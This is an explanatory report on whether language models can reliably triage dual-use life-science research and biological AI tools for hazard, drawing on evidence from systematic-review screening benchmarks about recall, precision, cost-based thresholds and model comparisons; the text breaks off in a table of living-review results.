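# Can language models reliably triage dual-use research and tools for hazard?

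## What hazard triage is, and why systematic reviews are a useful precedent

Hazard triage is a first sorting of research papers, grant proposals or software tools by how much harm they might help someone do. It determines which items go to the few available experts, who then judge how dangerous each one is. The life sciences produce a large volume of work to sort. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 52,000 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from a single server for 2024 and 2025 alone. Several organisations now use or plan to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this first sorting.

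There are few direct measurements of how well language models triage research and tools for hazard. Researchers have measured a similar task, screening studies for systematic reviews, far more thoroughly, and that work is the best available guide to what can go wrong.

### Dual-use research and biological AI tools

Dual-use research is research with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could also use to cause harm. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) describes this as deliberate harm to people, animals, crops or the environment. For example, studies of the brain can lead to treatments for Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, but the same knowledge could in principle help someone manipulate how people think or move.

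By that standard, much ordinary biology is dual-use, so the label alone doesn't help anyone much in deciding what to look at first. WHO therefore has a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could easily use to cause harm with little or no modification. Triage is mostly an attempt to find this smaller group.

WHO also separates hazard from risk. A hazard is an object, situation or piece of information that could cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The distinction matters when screening abstracts, because an abstract contains some evidence about hazard but almost none about who might use the work, or with what skills and equipment.

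A biological AI tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins, genomes or pathogen properties. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe such tools as narrow but highly capable. A typical harmless one takes a site on a target protein and proposes a new protein that will bind to it, which is useful in drug design. Other names include "biological design tools" and "biological foundation models". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls them all "biological tools" and cautions in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that they do not all present the same level of risk. Judging them properly means looking at what each one can do, how mature it is, who can get access to it and what its use might lead to.

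### Who wants the sorting done

Funders have the most pressing reason to triage research for hazard, at least in the United States. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier dual-use rules with a policy that bars federal money for the most dangerous kinds of life-science research. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy's definitions. Funding agencies must then check every life-science proposal they are considering and look for cases that the researchers and their institutions missed. An independent review body may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. The policy does not call for language models, but it creates a lot of the kind of reading that people now give them.

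The same policy only encourages journals to consider special review procedures for potentially dangerous manuscripts. Many editors already assess dual-use implications voluntarily, though WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) describes the practice as inconsistent across publishing. Preprint servers have less time to assess submissions. Sharma and colleagues, who drew their papers from the biology preprint server bioRxiv, say its checks on new submissions put speed ahead of the in-depth risk assessment typical of formal journals.

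Governments and tool developers have software to triage. The US policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but the White House will convene a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. Developers have to decide how openly to release their tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, promotes managed access, in which users' access to a tool depends on its risk level. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* says this approach can reduce misuse while keeping the benefits. To apply it, a developer must first sort tools by hazard.

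These users also act at different times. A funder can stop an experiment before it starts, and an editor can ask for changes before a paper appears. Someone who flags a tool after its release can warn people about it but may be unable to withdraw it.

### Finding, triaging and assessing

People often conflate three jobs that need different skills. Finding candidates means collecting everything that might be worth a look. Triage means deciding which candidates an expert should see, and a flag marks an item to be sent to that expert. Assessment means working out in depth what an item makes possible, for whom, and how much it adds to what is already public.

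*Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a platform that will eventually search the web automatically for new tools. A specialised language model will then do a preliminary risk screen based on the tools' technical descriptions and help set priorities for expert review. Systematic assessment of each tool's capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse is a separate step.

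Existing projects are easy to misread without this distinction between finding and assessment. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used a language-model filter to find papers for its database that introduced a relevant type of biological AI model. The Global Risk Index is an assessment, in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 tools.

Triage is the sorting step between searching for items and writing the final hazard assessment, and the question here is only whether language models can do that step reliably. A model could find every new protein-design tool and still be poor at picking the few that deserve concern, or it could pick them well but be unfit to write the final assessment. A reliable triage screen passes on nearly all the items that experts would have wanted to see, while keeping the total small enough for them to review.

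### How a systematic review works

A systematic review is a study of existing studies. Reviewers set a question and written eligibility criteria, then search several databases with deliberately broad queries. In the first stage of selection, called title-and-abstract screening, they keep or exclude each record based on its title and abstract alone. They then read the remaining papers in full, make a final decision on each, and extract and combine the findings of those they include.

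Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, give the counts for one such project, on how people read social meaning into gaze. (A scoping review is similar to a systematic review but maps a broad field.) Their searches produced 5,291 unique records. The lead reviewer discarded 4,160 based on the title alone, which left 1,131 for title-and-abstract screening. Two human screens and two language-model screens each covered all 1,131, and the team sought the full text of the 922 that at least one screen had kept. They obtained 859, and the lead reviewer read these and judged 316 eligible.

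The language model screens records at the title-and-abstract stage. In this project, it received a prompt with the eligibility criteria, written in ordinary language and adapted from the human screeners' manual, along with files listing each record's identifier, title and abstract. It labeled each record "include", "unclear" or "exclude", with a fourth label for excluded papers whose reference lists looked worth searching. It was instructed to answer "unclear" when the abstract gave too little information, and the team treated that answer as a vote to keep the record.

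Older screening software generally had to learn from examples that reviewers had already labelled, whereas a language model can start from the written criteria. This is much of the appeal for hazard triage, since nobody has a large set of labelled hazardous papers to train on.

### Counting what a screen gets right and wrong

If "unclear" counts as "keep", the screen either keeps or excludes each item, which gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is a relevant item that the screen keeps, and a false positive is an irrelevant item that it keeps. A false negative, or miss, is a relevant item that it excludes, and a true negative is an irrelevant item that it excludes. Classifying these outcomes requires a reference standard, the set of judgements taken as correct. In systematic reviews, this is normally the human reviewers' own decisions.

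The counts below are for one small language model on one biomedical review. They come from a benchmark by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, which *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed. The model dates from 2024 and is weak by current standards, so the counts help illustrate the arithmetic but are little evidence of what today's systems can do.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
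|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 82 (true positives) | 281 (false positives) | 363 |
| Model excludes | 90 (false negatives) | 4,048 (true negatives) | 4,138 |
| Total | 172 | 4,329 | 4,501 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are relevant: 172 / 4,501, or 3.8%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the screen keeps: 82 / 172, or 48%.
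- Lost evidence is the share of relevant items that the screen wrongly excludes: 90 / 172, or 52%. It always equals one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of kept items that are relevant: 82 / 363, or 23%.
- Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that the screen correctly excludes: 4,048 / 4,329, or 94%.

For hazard triage, read "hazardous" for "relevant" and "harmless" for "irrelevant".

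Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not in the list because it is very misleading when targets are rare. The model in the table scores 92%, but another model in the same benchmark scored 96% by excluding every record it classified, and it found none of the 172 relevant studies. Specificity has the same weakness, since this second model's specificity is 100%.

A false positive wastes some of a reader's time at the next stage, but a false negative may remove evidence for good, so Madeyski and colleagues put lost evidence first when they judge a screen. They add that an item the model cannot classify should go back to a person and count as kept in the scoring. The original benchmark dropped such items from its totals, so it left out work that a person still has to do.

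### What the two tasks share, and where they may part

In both eligibility screening and hazard triage, the targets are rare. Relevant studies made up under 4% of the records in the table, and seriously hazardous papers are presumably rarer, though nobody has a firm figure.

Both tasks also use short texts. Review screeners work from titles and abstracts. Sharma and colleagues did the same when they had a language model score preprints for dual-use content, and RAND's pipeline will start from technical descriptions.

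Both tasks also have written criteria for the model to apply. The United States Government lists seven kinds of outcome that make research with a biological agent potentially dangerous, and describes its new approach as risk-based, whereas the old one relied on lists. Software can match list entries by keyword, but a person or a language model has to read the research to judge what an experiment is likely to produce.

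The last and most awkward resemblance is that nobody sees the misses. In the gaze review, all four screens that fed the full-text stage excluded the same 209 records. Figalová and colleagues did not retrieve those papers, and they acknowledge that eligible studies may be among them. A casual look through the excluded records would give little warning. In the table's example, the excluded pile contains more than half of the relevant studies, but only about one in 46 of its records is relevant.

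Hazard triage also differs from systematic reviewing in ways that could each invalidate the comparison. Reviewers can usually settle whether a study is eligible by reading it in full against criteria they wrote themselves, but hazard has no agreed labels of that kind. WHO states that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, so two competent experts may read the same paper and disagree about whether a screen should have flagged it. Recall is calculated from such labels, so disagreement about them makes it less meaningful.

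Authors' incentives also differ between systematic reviews and hazard triage. Someone who has run a clinical trial generally wants reviewers to find it, and writes the abstract accordingly. A researcher whose proposal meets the US definition of dangerous work loses the chance of federal funding, and one whose proposal might meet it faces a risk-benefit analysis and outside review, so both have a reason to understate the hazard. The policy's penalties for false statements include up to five years without federal life-science funds, but they don't prevent honest omissions, and WHO reports that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. The text that reaches the model may therefore leave out the signs of hazard it is meant to detect.

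A single mistake can also matter more in hazard triage than in a systematic review. A review that loses one study out of 172 will often reach much the same conclusion, but the harm from dual-use work could be concentrated in very few items. NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks at the convergence of AI* describes a scenario in which a sophisticated actor uses biological AI tools to design and release an engineered agent, with damage equal to that of the COVID-19 pandemic or much worse. Technical, regulatory and safety barriers stand between a missed paper and such an event. Still, a screen with 95% recall could miss the most hazardous item.

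## The trade-off between missing hazards and flagging too much

Any screen can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure means little without the number of items that experts had to read. Most screens flag any item whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The right threshold depends on how rare the hazards are and how much worse it is to miss one than to waste an expert's time.

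### Moving the threshold

In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) measured the trade-off on a review of research about automating reviews. Two pools of configurations (models with particular prompts) voted on each title and abstract. One pool had five strong configurations, and the other had ten with high recall. The combined screen kept a record if either pool cast enough votes for it, and changing the number required moved the threshold.

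| Recall | Precision | Records nobody had to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.275 | about 90% |
| at least 0.98 | 0.411 | 93.7% |
| above 0.95 | 0.450 | 94.3% |

At perfect recall, a reviewer reads between three and four kept records for each relevant one. Lowering recall by two percentage points reduces that to about two and a half, and lowering it by another three reduces it very little further. However, the records that Zabaleta and Lin first labelled by hand included only 52 relevant ones, so the rows of the table differ by a missed paper or two.

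A team can also set a screen to favor precision over recall. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.72 for a screen on reviews of seven pathogens. Only about a fifth of the papers it selected were irrelevant, but it missed more than a quarter of the relevant ones. That might be acceptable for a quick overview of a field, but it is a poor setting for hazard triage.

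*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser-based screening tool that lets users set the threshold, because the best threshold depends on the estimated prevalence of relevant records.

### Precision falls as hazards get rarer

The effect of prevalence follows from the definitions. Among N items, a screen produces:

- true flags = recall × prevalence × N
- false flags = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × N

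Precision is true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 incoming papers and tools are hazardous, and that the screen has a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Those are the figures otto-SR's developers report for their language-model system, which is built for systematic reviews. The screen would flag about 97 of the hazardous items and about 2,098 (2.1%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Experts would receive about 2,200 flags, of which only about 4% would be correct.

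At a prevalence of 12%, the same screen has a precision of about 86%. Prevalence that high is not unusual in systematic reviews. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) used eight drug reviews with inclusion rates from 1.6% to 27%, including one at 12.2%.

| Prevalence | Hazardous items per 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
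|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 2,100 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 97 | 2,098 | 4.4% |
| 1.6% | 1,600 | 1,547 | 2,066 | 43% |
| 12% | 12,000 | 11,604 | 1,848 | 86% |
| 27% | 27,000 | 26,109 | 1,533 | 94% |

Even with a precision of 4%, the screen greatly narrows the search for hazards. About one in 23 flagged items is hazardous, compared with one in 1,000 before screening, and the nearly 98,000 excluded items contain only about three hazards.

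In the first two rows, almost all the items in the experts' queue are false alarms. Nobody knows whether the true number of hazards is closer to 10 or 100, and because false alarms dominate in both cases, the length of the queue would be little help in estimating it. When hazards are this rare, specificity largely determines how much the experts have to read. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the screen would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half its flags to be right.

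All of this assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes an equivalent assumption when he works out how an item's probability should change with the base rate. In practice, both may change. A stream of all life-science papers contains many obviously harmless ones that a screen should easily exclude. A stream of only virology papers would probably contain a higher share of hazards, but also more borderline papers that a model could wrongly flag.

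A model's scores also need correcting for prevalence. Suppose its probabilities are accurate for a test set in which 12% of items are hazardous, and it gives one paper a 50% chance of being hazardous. By Elkan's formula, a paper with the same features has only about a 0.7% chance of being hazardous in a stream where prevalence is 0.1%. If a team tunes its threshold on a test set rich in hazards and then applies it to ordinary publications, many flagged papers will be much less likely to be hazardous than their scores suggest.

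### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an item is hazardous. Flagging a harmless item wastes a review, which costs R, and excluding a hazardous item costs M. The expected cost of flagging is then (1 − p) × R, and the expected cost of excluding is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p > R / (R + M)

The right threshold for flagging depends only on how many times worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. Doctors and patients make the same calculation, usually without noticing. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1 / (1 + 4) is 20%.

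An expert spends the same time reviewing a flag whether it turns out to be true or false, yet the derivation counts that time only for false flags. Elkan warns against cost tables whose entries are measured from different baselines, and shows that a table supplied with a well-known set of bank-loan data is incoherent for this reason. The formula still works if M is the harm from a miss minus the cost of the review that the miss avoided. At the ratios below, this correction makes hardly any difference.

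If a miss is 10 times as costly as a wasted review, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At 1,000 to 1 it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. These lead to very different policies. In the example with 100 hazards, the average flag has a 4.4% chance of being right, which is too low to justify a review at 10 to 1. Flagging nothing would actually be cheaper. The costs, counted in wasted reviews, are:

| Policy | Miss costs 10 reviews | Miss costs 1,000 reviews |
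|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Use the screen | about 2,130 | about 5,400 |
| Flag everything | 99,900 | 99,900 |

(If the screen gave graded scores, a team working at 10 to 1 could still pick out the few items above 9%.) Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, is based on comparing a test with the two extremes in this way. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains the method.

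The screen in the example is better than both flagging nothing and reading everything when a miss is between about 22 and about 30,000 times as bad as a wasted review. So a team doesn't need to know the exact ratio to justify using such a screen. Choosing the threshold is harder, because at high ratios a tenfold change in the ratio moves the threshold about tenfold.

### Why 1,000 to 1 is hard to defend or refute

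Systematic reviewers can argue from experience about whether to weight a missed study 10 times as heavily as a false alarm, because they have some idea of how a missed study affects a result. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 for hazard depends on events that have mostly never happened. Suppose an expert review costs $200 and a pandemic caused by misuse would cost $10 trillion. Then 1,000 to 1 implies that missing one hazardous paper raises the chance of such a pandemic by about one in 50 million. An estimate of one in 5 million would justify a ratio of 10,000 to 1, and an estimate of one in 500 million would justify 100 to 1. Experience is unlikely to show which estimate is right, because under any of them a screen could miss hazardous papers for decades without visible consequences.

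Published estimates of the most extreme biological risks are just as far apart. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of human extinction in three ways. An informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a median of 2% by 2100 for engineered pandemics, or about one in 5,000 a year if spread evenly. A model based on research with potential pandemic pathogens gave between 0.16 and 8 in 10 million a year. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks and wars gave between 5 and 14 in 10 million a year. The highest annual figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest.

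A missed paper could do serious damage well short of extinction. But even for a pandemic arising from this kind of research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an annual probability of 0.016% to 0.8%, a range that spans a factor of 50. They note that when death tolls follow a power law like the one they use, most of the expected deaths come from rare, catastrophic events. The average harm from a missed paper therefore depends mostly on the cases with the least data.

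Triage needs an estimate of the risk from the information that research produces, and that may be the hardest number to get. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, discuss a large risk assessment that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It quantified the risk from laboratory accidents and some deliberate threats, but not from the information that the research produces. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer explicit estimates, even very uncertain ones, because people can then see what they disagree about. That seems right for triage too, because every threshold implies some ratio between the harm of a missed hazard and the harm of a needless flag, even if a team sets the threshold because its experts have time for only 500 flags.

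### Stated confidence is not a probability

The cost formula also requires a real probability, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had models attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each decision in two reviews. They calculated the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and how often the model was right, so 0 is ideal. Measured against the studies finally included in the larger review, the error for single models ranged from 0.43 to 0.79. Pairing two models reduced it to between 0.14 and 0.19, but recall was still poor, with the best version of that pair finding only 31 of the 71 studies.

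Asking a model to reconsider its answer doesn't seem to help much either. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha sent a record back to the model whenever its first answer was hedged or had less than high confidence, and added a separate classifier's judgment. They did this for 22% of records, and no decisions changed. The result comes from a single small model, so it may not hold for stronger ones.

Some classifiers rank items well but give wrong probabilities. For these, Elkan recommends finding the best cut-off by experiment. This is feasible for a systematic review, where people can label a sample, but much harder for hazard triage, because a sample of ordinary papers may contain no hazardous ones.

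### Several filters in a row

Triage is rarely the only filter. Suppose that a search finds 95% of hazardous items, a language model keeps 95% of those, and the expert recognises 90% of the ones that arrive. The whole system then catches

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81

so it loses 19 of every 100 hazardous items, although no single stage loses more than 10%. To catch 95% overall, three equal stages would each need a recall of about 98.3%.

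The multiplication is exact only if each figure was measured on the items that reach that stage. If all three figures instead come from tests on the same full set, the combined recall could be anywhere from 80% (if each stage misses different items) to 90% (if the misses overlap completely).

People chain filters because the false-alarm rates multiply too, which leaves fewer false flags. If a second, equally accurate screen checked the flags from the worked example, and the two screens made independent errors, false flags would fall from about 2,098 to 44. Precision would rise to 68%, but about three more hazards would be missed. Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, because a borderline abstract is likely to be hard for both screens to classify.

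The alternative is to flag an item if either screen flags it. Godhwani and Benrimoh tried both rules with a pair of models on their larger review. The pair found 31 of the 71 relevant studies and kept 396 irrelevant records when one vote was enough, compared with 22 and 80 when both models had to agree.

A model that does well at the first stage can also still do poorly at later ones. Zabaleta and Lin tested one model on every stage, using a set of 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records when screening titles and abstracts, but in the last stage, extracting details from the text, it got every field right for only 4 of 33 papers.

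### Why accuracy is a poor guide

In the worked example, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, while the screen that catches 97 of the 100 hazards would be only 97.9% accurate. The same effect appears in real data, in the benchmark model that scored 96% without finding any relevant studies.

Accuracy can be misleading even when every model finds some of the relevant studies. On Godhwani and Benrimoh's larger review, the most accurate configuration (98.6%) found 15 of the 71 studies, while the least accurate (75%) found 60, more than any other single model.

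Madeyski and colleagues found an even larger example when they reanalysed *SESR-Eval* (2025), a dataset of 34,528 labelled articles from 24 software-engineering reviews. One review had 9,695 articles, 515 of them relevant. The models are now old, but the metric still has the same problem.

| Model | Misses | False positives | Accuracy | Lost evidence | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
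| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | 94.4% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 94.3% | 43.9% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 5.8% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Ministral 8B | 0 | 9,180 | 5.3% | 0% | undefined | undefined |

The last two columns give the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and a weighted version of it. The MCC is the ordinary correlation between the model's decisions and the reference standard, with "keep" as 1 and "exclude" as 0. With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives, the formula is:

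MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means complete disagreement. A model can't get a high MCC just by excluding nearly everything. But the formula gives the same result if FP and FN are swapped, so a miss counts no more than a false alarm.

Madeyski and colleagues therefore count each relevant item as w items, multiplying TP and FN by w before they calculate the coefficient. With their default weight of 10, GPT-4o scores best in the table. It loses 5.8% of the evidence, whereas the most accurate model loses 63.3%. The weighted measure also penalizes false positives, so GPT-4.1 nano scores badly for keeping most of the irrelevant studies, even though it misses fewer relevant ones than GPT-4o.

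The MCC and the weighted version ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews where a comparison was possible, and in all 12 the weighted version's top model lost less evidence. Few researchers use either measure. Of the 29 papers on language-model screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, 17 reported accuracy and three reported the MCC. Five claimed savings in workload, but none of those assigned a penalty to misses.

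### Testing the default weight of 10

In the 12 reviews where the two measures disagreed, the weighted choice overtook the other at weights between 1.1 and 6.4, with a median of about 2.7. Madeyski and colleagues think this supports a conservative default weight of 10, though they concede that they have "no independent rationale for this value". One of the papers they examined used a weight of 30.

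A simpler test is to add the false positives in the table to w times the misses and choose the option with the lowest total. GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest total for weights from about 1.2 to 7, and GPT-4o from about 7 to 250. Above that, reading all 9,695 articles has the lowest total. The default weight of 10 is reasonable for this review because any weight from about 7 to 250 gives the same choice. At a weight of 1,000, none of these models should be used for screening. The weighted MCC still ranks GPT-4o first at that weight, and it can't be used to compare GPT-4o with reading everything because it is undefined for a screen that keeps every article.

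The default weight of 10 looks worse when relevant items are rarer. If they made up 0.1% of the total instead of 5.3%, and the models kept the same recall and specificity, the weighted MCC would rank GPT-4.1 mini first, although it loses 43.9% of the evidence. By the simpler test, which weighs misses directly against wasted reviews, GPT-4o would be the better of the two only if a miss were more than about 400 times as bad as a wasted review. A weight of 10 may be cautious for systematic reviews, but for rare hazards it can favour the screen that misses more. Anyone who evaluates a hazard screen should therefore publish all four counts and test a wide range of assumptions about how much worse a miss is than a wasted review.

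## How accurately language models screen studies

Results from published tests of language models as screeners vary widely. In the most favourable test, a system found 96.7% of the relevant studies, many more than pairs of human screeners did. In the least favourable, eight recent models missed an average of 59% of the relevant records. How accurate we should expect hazard triage to be depends partly on why these results differ so much.

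### otto-SR against human screeners

otto-SR, whose recall and specificity the previous section used in its worked example, also extracts data from articles and judges their risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test on 32,357 citations from five systematic reviews. The reference standard was what the original reviewers had decided after reading the full papers. Graduate-level researchers, working in pairs as review teams usually do, provided the comparison.

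| | Recall | Specificity | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Human pairs | 81.7% | 98.1% | 18.3% |

At almost the same specificity, the human pairs missed more than five times as much of the evidence. But they were not the original reviewers, whose decisions define the right answers and who would therefore score 100%. The test shows that otto-SR reproduces an expert team's decisions better than capable newcomers do. That is impressive, but narrower than the "superhuman performance" that Cao, the project's leader, claimed in a 2026 conference abstract of the same title.

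The team also used otto-SR to repeat and update a whole issue of reviews in two days. The issue came from Cochrane, an international organisation known for its rigorous health reviews, and contained 12 reviews with 146,276 citations. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the reviews, was 0 to 0.25. This suggests that about three of the 12 reviews each had at least one study wrongly excluded.

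It also found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64, and two people checked every discrepancy. Some of the 50 extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. However, the study's first abstract, reproduced in Price (2025), *Research Article (preprint)*, gives a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. The additional evidence made results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in a third.

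This second test is closer to hazard triage than the first because its targets were so rare. Eligible studies made up about 0.08% of the citations, near the 0.1% prevalence in the previous section's worked example. A language-model system can evidently keep nearly all the relevant items at that prevalence, at least when the criteria are medical.

Otto-SR's developers ran both tests. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide for health librarians, Cao is a medical student at the University of Toronto, and his team includes people from Harvard and MIT. The system screens with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. As of 2026 the developers had not released it publicly, though people could sign up for a preview, so most review teams cannot yet try it on their own topics. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis* reports that Cochrane has started a separate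 evaluation of AI tools and sees methodological limitations in many existing tests.

### Software-engineering reviews

The unfavourable result comes from *SESR-Eval*, the software-engineering dataset behind the previous section's comparison of accuracy and lost evidence. Its creators checked the data files of 169 reviews and found 24 with usable data on people's screening decisions. About 12% of the records were relevant. Each model received the review's own criteria and a general prompt with no worked examples. The creators considered a screen useful if its recall was above 95% and its precision around 50%. None of the nine models they first tested met this standard, and the seven larger ones found only 42% to 66% of the relevant records.

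In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) then tested eight newer models on a 5% sample containing 1,726 records. The sample gave extra weight to small reviews, so 21% of its records were relevant.

| Model | Lost evidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (the best older model for recall) | 36% | 0.51 |
| Average of seven older models | 49% | 0.58 |
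| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 52% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56% | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 60% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 0.75 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 0.71 |
| Average of eight newer models | 59% | 0.64 |

These figures pool all the records. If each review counts equally, the newer models lost 52% and the older ones 42%. Huotala and colleagues also ran two of the newer models on the full dataset. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 53% and Qwen 3.6 Plus lost 48%, compared with an average of 47% for the older models.

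The newer models seem to be stricter, not worse at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly kept only about 45 of the sample's roughly 1,370 irrelevant records, whereas GPT-4o wrongly kept about 220. But Claude Opus 4.7 missed 93 more relevant records than GPT-4o. By the rule in the previous section, GPT-4o is the better choice if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a wasted review. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which treats both kinds of error alike, hardly changed between the generations. On pooled records, it averaged 0.43 for the older models and 0.41 for the newer ones. When each review counted equally, it averaged 0.35 for the older models and 0.37 for the newer ones. Huotala and colleagues conclude that progress on this task "has largely stalled".

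The researchers ran six of the eight newer models at low reasoning effort to save money, and they describe those results as a lower bound. The other two, Qwen 3.6 Plus at medium effort and DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort, lost the least evidence of the eight. However, their precision was below the group's average, so they may have lost less only because they were more lenient. The test therefore doesn't show whether more reasoning helps.

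Few results exist for other recent models. Among the studies that Huotala and colleagues summarise, Behrouzian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews and measured recall between 0.32 and 0.72. Qiu and colleagues (2026) developed their settings on one study, checked them on two others, and reported 100% recall with 86% to 93% specificity. The 2026 results therefore still disagree. There do not yet seem to be comparable figures for later models.

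The choice of review affected the results much more than the choice of model. On the full dataset, individual models lost between 34% and 58% of the evidence. Averaged over models, the loss ranged from 18% in a review about predicting software defects to 85% in one about minimum viable products, which are early, stripped-down versions of a product. Huotala and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to every decision on the sample. Switching from the best language model to the worst reduced the odds of a correct decision by about a third, while switching from the easiest review to the hardest reduced them by more than 99%. (Correct decisions are also easier in a review with few relevant papers, so this comparison partly reflects prevalence.)

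Different models also tend to make the same decisions. Huotala and colleagues measured this with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance and copes well when most answers are "exclude":

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between models, measured by AC1, averaged 0.86 over all pairs of nine models on the full dataset. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because most records are easy to exclude. But the models were right about 87% of the time, so two models with independent errors would agree on only about 77% of records. An AC1 of 0.86 implies agreement on roughly 90%. The models evidently share many of their mistakes, which limits what a team can gain by adding a second model.

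### Cochrane reviews and a living review

Two other tests on medical reviews help explain the gap. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) took all 23 reviews from one issue of the Cochrane Library. They repeated the original searches and used each review's final list of included studies as the reference standard. They first tested six models on 800 records, about a third of them relevant, using prompts that favoured inclusion to different degrees.

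Sanghera and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint that three human researchers found between 72% and 77.5% of the relevant studies in this small set. GPT-4o found 91% and wrongly kept 10% of the irrelevant records. GPT-3.5 found all the relevant studies but wrongly kept 61% of the irrelevant records. Reviews that were hard for people tended to be harder for the models too, though the link was weak.

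The researchers then ran the best combinations of model and prompt on all 119,695 records from the full search. Recall ranged from 0.756 to 1.000 and precision from 0.004 to 0.096, so a reader would have to go through between 10 and 250 kept records for each relevant study. Precision was low mostly because only 271 records (0.23%) were relevant. At that prevalence, a model with GPT-3.5's recall and specificity on the small set would have a precision of about 0.004, which matches the lowest value observed.

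These precision figures also slightly understate the models' performance. A model gets a false positive for keeping a paper that the original reviewer may also have kept on its abstract and rejected only after reading the full text. *SESR-Eval* criticises reconstructing exclusions from repeated searches for this reason.

The other test used a living systematic review, which researchers update as new studies appear. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o screen records for trials of drugs that act on dopamine pathways in people with depression. They developed their prompts on 1,045 records and tested them on the remaining records from the original search and on two later updates.

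| | Kept by people at the abstract stage | Of these, kept by GPT-4o | Included after full text | Of these, kept by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 290 | 91% | 60 | 100% |
| First update | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Second update | 12 | 58% | 2 | 100% |

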